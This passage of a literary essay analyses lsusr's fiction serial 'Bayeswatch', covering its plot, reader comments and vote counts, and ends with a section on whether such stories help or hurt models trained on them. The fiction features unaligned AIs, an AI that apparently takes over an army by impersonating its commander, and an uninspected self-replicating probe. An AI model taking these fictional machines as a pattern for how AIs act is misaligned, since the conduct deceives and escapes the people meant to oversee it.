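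Researchers might need to keep a captured AI to develop a vaccine or recognise a second outbreak, and the agents could risk releasing this one partly because they had protection against its virus. But an agency worried about misuse would hardly choose a lock that opens for anyone with the right antibodies, and Bayeswatch would have bombed a private company for keeping the same machine. In the vault the Z-Day AI was unaligned but not rogue, since it had no way to act until Bayeswatch's own agents gave it a laptop and a city.

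Vi's defence also assumes that saving Bayeswatch is the same as saving the world, which Miriam's forest comparison calls into question. If the agency makes a catastrophe more likely, the people of Juba died to preserve a source of the danger. If it makes one less likely, their deaths might be the lesser harm, but then the agency should be able to say so to outsiders. The operation also didn't achieve much. It found the base and destroyed the em, but Sherine herself escaped.

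### What Vi would ask for

Later in the session Vi lists what field agents have to do. They destroy engineers' life's work in front of them, throw away miracle cures that might help an AI escape, and booby-trap scientists' cars. Eliza offers her an honourable discharge. Vi refuses with her usual line about saving the world. Eliza asks what for, and what Vi would tell an aligned superintelligence to do if she had one.

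Vi says that if she had one, she wouldn't be working for Bayeswatch. When Eliza presses her, Vi answers, "Abstract morality is masturbation for philosophers," and asks Eliza to let her do her job. Eliza had promised that her own hard drive is wiped after each session, but she sends off her report before erasing herself. She puts Vi on medical leave to heal "her connection to humanity", and Vi goes home to an apartment she has rented for a year and never furnished.

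David Udell, a reader who commented on lsusr's episode, thinks Vi makes the same mistake as the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky once asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would be very careful and ask for advice. Asked what advice he would give himself, he said the question was difficult and he would rather wait until it came up. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had run away "like a startled squirrel" and that he asked too little of the future because he had never pictured any future in enough detail. It's hard to see what use unlimited power would be to someone who hasn't admitted to wanting anything. Udell thinks Vi believes that being serious about protecting something means never letting herself think about what she is aiming for.

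The criticism matters because every time Vi destroys one of those miracle cures, she is judging that the safety gained is worth more than the cure. Someone who has never thought about what good machines could do for people will tend to underestimate the loss from destroying them, and will find it hard to tell when the agency has gone too far.

Still, Vi's first answer is sensible, since an aligned superintelligence would put Bayeswatch out of business. She can do her job without a theory of the ideal future, because almost any good future requires that people survive. Caution and advice also seem a reasonable start for someone with unlimited power, and a secret agent with a detailed plan for humanity would be more alarming than one without. Vi is also talking to her employer's therapist, who can suspend her. But none of this explains the contempt in her answer. It may go back to her studies,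 when she found that many so-called alignment researchers were writing thinly disguised philosophy that nobody could prove wrong. She had good reason to dislike their work, but she seems to have dismissed the question along with it.

### The singularity war

In lsusr's *Bayeswatch 11*, Vi is still on leave and will receive her salary for life as long as she never speaks about her employer. She visits Trinity's collective, which has been buying tanks, and asks to join. She explains that the agency's monopoly on force worked while ordinary people couldn't coordinate, but that its threats have looked much less credible since the broadcast.

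Bayeswatch could lose its power to deter people without losing any of its weapons, if they came to believe that enough others would defy it. Suppose the agency can destroy ten illegal laboratories a month. If ten people build one, each can expect to be bombed, and most would rather not try. If a thousand people build one in the same month, each faces a 1% chance of being bombed, and the risk is worth taking for anyone who values the machine at more than a hundredth of what they would lose in a strike.

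Vi carries an empty briefcase with the same mark as the one from the vault. Trinity works out that the law forbids Vi to reveal secrets in speech or writing but doesn't mention joining minds. Before the procedure, Vi spends a long time inspecting the equipment and points out a device that can make the transfer one-way. Trinity insists that the collective never uses it for this and turns it off. When the minds are joined, Vi finds five mindless brains and one competing personality, which had been controlling all the bodies. The five side with her and the sixth mind breaks, leaving only Vi.

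The collective could steal people only through an unequal connection, and Vi got it to give up that advantage by asking about it in front of a notary. This is clever detective work and also another theft, since she now has six more bodies and whatever army came with them. lsusr never says what, if anything, remained of the original Trinity.

War follows in the twelfth episode. One reader infers that Vi controls the side loyal to Bayeswatch, and that Miriam, under Sherine's control, kills Vi's original body. In the last episode Trinity commands a headquarters that enemy forces will overrun within an hour. She uses Vi's access codes and calls in the favour Eitan owes Vi, so the mind in charge is presumably still Vi's. Colonel Qiang, who commanded the soldiers at the barbell factory, now works for her. He joined because she was building a ship that could carry people away from Earth.

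Trinity asks Eitan to use his laser to cut a path through the wreckage of satellites in orbit, and he agrees. Then she tells Qiang that the ship will never carry anyone. She cancelled its life support months ago and kept up the story that it would carry people as propaganda. "We were born on Earth. We will die on Earth," she says. "Space is for our children." She has built a von Neumann machine, a probe that makes copies of itself from the materials it finds. It needs two hours before launch, and Qiang, who had said holding out that long would be suicide, promises her the time.

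If every probe made one copy of itself a year, there would be about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) after thirty years. No agency could track them all down, so the goal built into the first one will matter enormously. Eliza's hypothetical question has become a practical one, and Trinity must already have answered it in some form when she built the machine. She doesn't tell Qiang her answer, or whether the "children" are copies of people's minds or something entirely new. A former Bayeswatch agent is about to release the sort of machine she spent her career destroying, and nobody has inspected it.

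It is also unclear who started the war. Vi had an army and a reason to act before the agency lost its remaining authority, but she is losing, which would be strange if she had planned it. Sherine may be directing the machines on the other side, may have joined them because she hates Bayeswatch more, or may be fighting for a third side. The recitation at Natanz fits either someone who wants to rule well or someone who has handed the world to a machine she believes will rule well. The series ends as Qiang bows and leaves the room, with the probe still on the ground.

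## How readers on LessWrong responded

lsusr leaves so much of the war unexplained that readers tried to reconstruct it in the comments, as they had with several earlier episodes. They also voted on each one. In April 2025, according to LessWrong's index of fiction, the fifteen episodes had 790 points and 118 comments between them, or about 53 points and eight comments each.

| Episode | Points | Comments |
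|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 13 |
| 2 | 79 | 11 |
| 3 | 55 | 6 |
| 4 | 47 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 18 |
| 6 | 52 | 8 |
| 6.5 | 18 | 1 |
| 7 | 51 | 6 |
| 8 | 34 | 6 |
| 9 | 45 | 15 |
| 9.5 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 106 | 7 |
| 11 | 38 | 12 |
| 12 | 37 | 8 |
| 13 | 56 | 4 |

Points are upvotes minus downvotes, and established members' votes count for more, so 50 points doesn't mean that 50 people liked an episode. Many people read without voting, and voters don't have to give a reason.

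The scores mostly fall after the first two episodes, but that is weak evidence that the stories got worse. People who give up on a serial stop voting on it, and newcomers usually start at the beginning. Scores for lsusr's Luna Lovegood story also fell, from 153 points for part 1 to 56 for part 11. The main exception is episode 10, with 106 points. That wasn't simply a good week for lsusr's stories, because another one, *Interview with Skynet*, got only 49 the next day.

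*Bayeswatch* was a moderate success by lsusr's standards. *Moses and the Class Struggle*, a separate story that lsusr posted on 1 April 2022, had 225 points, more than twice the score of any episode. The two late additions to the series came out three days later and got 32 and 18 points. lsusr plainly had an audience that week, but the additions filled gaps in a story that had ended six months earlier, and they offered little to anyone who hadn't read the rest.

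The number of comments is a poor guide to approval. Episode 5 has the most comments, 18, but a middling score, while the most popular episode has seven. People comment when they are confused or want to argue, and some only report typos, which lsusr often corrected. A few readers are still finding the series. Episode 9 had risen from 45 points to 50 by a later count on the page of lsusr's *Bayeswatch 9.5*, and episode 12 had risen from 37 to 42 by one on the page of *Bayeswatch 11*, though neither had gained a comment.

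### What the telling hides

Readers who like ideas enjoyed the early episodes. One, commenting on episode 8, compared the isolated stories to perfect little rings, each with one big jewel (the central idea) and everything else arranged to draw attention to it. A commenter on episode 2 said it recalled the best parts of *Accelerando*, a Charles Stross novel dense with allusions to research. lsusr replied with surprise that Stross had drawn on published science. Other readers continued the agents' reasoning. One argued that the barbell factory must still have been making prototypes, since at 500 units an hour there would have been far more bodies.

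Readers also tried not to spoil the stories for one another. One posted the research picture behind the barbell episode, then removed it after noticing that the site could display it beside the unopened story and give away the solution. lsusr tried to hide the picture behind a spoiler tag, but the tag covered only text, so lsusr settled for a link.

From the seventh episode on, the stories are harder to follow, because lsusr reports what people say and do but seldom what they think, and leaves out the scenes in which they make their plans. The best example is the raid on Natanz. At the end of episode 8, Miriam warns that the base's security is probably "entirely biological", by which she means human guards. Vi answers that she used to be a hacker and promises to have their security down in twelve hours. She then lets the guards arrest her, though most people would expect her to break into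 a computer. She probably carried the virus in. If so, the guards were the system she hacked, and lsusr had given the plan away to anyone who took "biological" literally.

This technique surprised one reader of episode 9, who had read books and watched films for years and thought such cuts were for audiences with short attention spans. The trick became obvious once the reader stopped thinking as the audience and asked how to mislead somebody without telling an outright lie. Someone replied with the example of *The Big Lebowski*, in which the Coen brothers put important facts in plain sight and then distract the audience with a funny character.

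lsusr seems to care about the difference between hiding and lying. lsusr's *Bayeswatch 11* originally had a line saying that Vi expected to find six unified consciousnesses when she joined the collective. A commenter called Measure asked, "Did she though?" Vi had just checked the machine for a one-way device, so she can hardly have expected an honest collective. lsusr agreed and deleted the line. Without it, readers have to infer what she knew, but nothing in the narration misleads them about it.

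Another reader thought the world of the stories was starting to feel "underpainted", and compared lsusr with William Gibson and Peter Watts, who also write in chopped sentences and jump between scenes, but first build up enough detail to cut from. The episode at Natanz had almost nothing to place it in Iran beyond two names and a mention of the Israelis. It's a fair complaint. Vi's plan can stay offstage because the previous episode contains the clues to it, but readers get no similar help picturing the base or the people who work there. The soldiers have no names and hardly any lines before Vi shoots them, which makes their deaths easy to pass over.

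Sometimes a cut merely baffled people. When episode 7 ended with Miriam patting the briefcase, one reader didn't get the punchline and asked four questions:

- Did the agents mean to capture the AI and use it?
- Would they spread more of the plague?
- Had they started it themselves?
- Did the briefcase contain vaccines?

Episode 8 came out two days later and revealed what was in the briefcase. The reader had guessed right about the captured AI and the vaccine, and the agents did go on to spread the plague. Nothing in the later account of Z-Day suggests that the agency started it. The reader hadn't understood the ending but had still guessed mostly right. lsusr had given enough information, but hadn't made it clear that the reader was supposed to guess.

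### Whether Vi is the villain

The longest interpretation in the comments on episode 9 starts from Vi's quarrel with the em. The commenter had wondered what episode 6 was for, and now saw it as preparation for this scene. Vi had already killed a group of children, the commenter argued, and at Natanz she shot soldiers who were only guarding their workplace, though she might have been able to walk around some of them and have them cured later. The commenter therefore suggested that the em might be the real hero.

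The text gives this some support. Miriam tells the control tower that she has "the vaccine and the cure", and if that is true, Vi had no need to shoot every infected soldier. But Miriam lies about much else in the same call, and lsusr mentioned only a vaccine when Vi opened the briefcase. The commenter didn't settle on the em as the hero either. Because neither side answers to voters, courts, juries or treaties, the commenter thought the whole conflict might be villains fighting over territory. The commenter also couldn't see how private interests were supposed to have captured the agency, and said the next episode would have to reveal the story's genre.

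Others tried to work out what had happened. One took Vi's counting as a sign that she had released the virus in the base herself, and thought Miriam was blaming a rogue AI to get permission to land. After going back to read episode 8, which they had skipped, this reader came up with a worse theory, in which the AI from the briefcase had taken over the Iranian army by impersonating its commander. Another reader had a simpler explanation, that the agents had released an AI they knew how to counter so that their unknown enemy would collect it, along with the beacon.

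The third reader was right, as Eliza confirms in *Bayeswatch 9.5*, which appeared almost seven months later. She never says how the virus got into the base, so the first reader's guess about Vi is good but unconfirmed.

The same episode takes up the moral question. The long comment had suggested that Vi might need to sit in a corner for a while and think about morality and goodness, and the medical leave that Eliza orders is close to that. lsusr may have taken the reader's advice, but Vi was already on medical leave in episode 11, a month after episode 9, and lsusr may have planned it before anybody commented. Eliza doesn't quite settle the question of villainy, since she works for the organisation that kept the AI in its basement.

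A reader of episode 4 blamed the whole world of the stories rather than Vi. The reader wrote that people in it use AI for trivial purposes, work very hard to keep anything from changing, and have learned nothing in what seems a very long time about getting AI to do anything really desirable. If they kept this up, the reader wrote, they would "lose in the end".

"Nothing" is a little harsh. The industry has standardised its architectures since Miriam's early days, so engineers have learned to build AI more systematically, but the barbell factory shows that they still haven't learned to say what they want from it. The reader's prediction held up well, since the agency's former agent is losing a war by the last episode.

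### Attempts to explain the ending

Episode 11 puzzled even regular readers. In it, Vi joins the collective, and within a few lines hers is the only mind left. One commenter asked, "What was that?" Another jokingly hinted at the explanation by answering, "Previously, on Bayeswatch." The scene makes sense only to readers who remember how the collective stole a body in episode 5, published nearly five months earlier.

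The commenter Randomized, Controlled asked whether Vi won because Trinity switched off the one-way device, which would be a design flaw, or because Vi was better at using her brain. Another commenter, tailcalled, thought the five brains had taken revenge on the mind that had captured them. Randomized, Controlled agreed that this was in the text but still wanted to know whether Vi had some secret that let them rebel.

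The two explanations fit together. Switching off the device gave the five brains the chance to join Vi, and what the collective had done to them may have made them want revenge. But lsusr calls the brains mindless, so they may have been incapable of wanting revenge and simply followed the stronger mind. Readers in the same thread also explained that the "ancillaries" were the bodies of people whose minds the collective had wiped or enslaved, and one recognised a reference to Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*.

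After the last episode, one reader laid out the war in eight steps, from Sherine's attempt to overthrow Bayeswatch to the launch of the probe. The reader had first suspected Vi of starting the war, but dropped the idea because she loses. The order of events is plausible, but the series stops before the launch, so the last step goes beyond the text. Another reader thanked lsusr for the series, saying they had come for the puns and stayed for the story.

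### Stories as training data

The reader who mentioned *Accelerando* made a more practical suggestion, that these stories might be in the training data of a future GPT. A model that had learned to recognise a short tale about an obvious failure could be useful, the reader thought, because real engineers would be reusing code in a hurry and shipping systems with faults their testers had missed. The comment doesn't say how the model would help, but presumably it would notice when someone's plan looked like the beginning of such a story.

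Later research supports part of this idea. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested several kinds of extra training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference on separate audits.

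Kutasov and colleagues did not test *Bayeswatch*, and their stories were nearly its opposite. Most of lsusr's machines behave badly, so a model might learn from them what to watch for, or it might learn that this is how AIs act. The experiment also measured the models' own conduct, whereas the reader hoped for a model that would notice other people's mistakes. Training on close copies of the test gave a weak result, which is another reason for caution. A model could learn that a barbell has no hands and still miss the next badly labelled picture. lsusr's agents often explain why a machine failed, which might help a model apply the lesson to new cases, but that would need to be tested.

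The stories are also very short. They take 37 minutes to read, which is about 9,000 words at 250 words a minute. In a training set of ten trillion words, that would be roughly one word in a billion, so very little of what a model learns about AI from fiction is likely to come from these stories unless somebody selects them on purpose.
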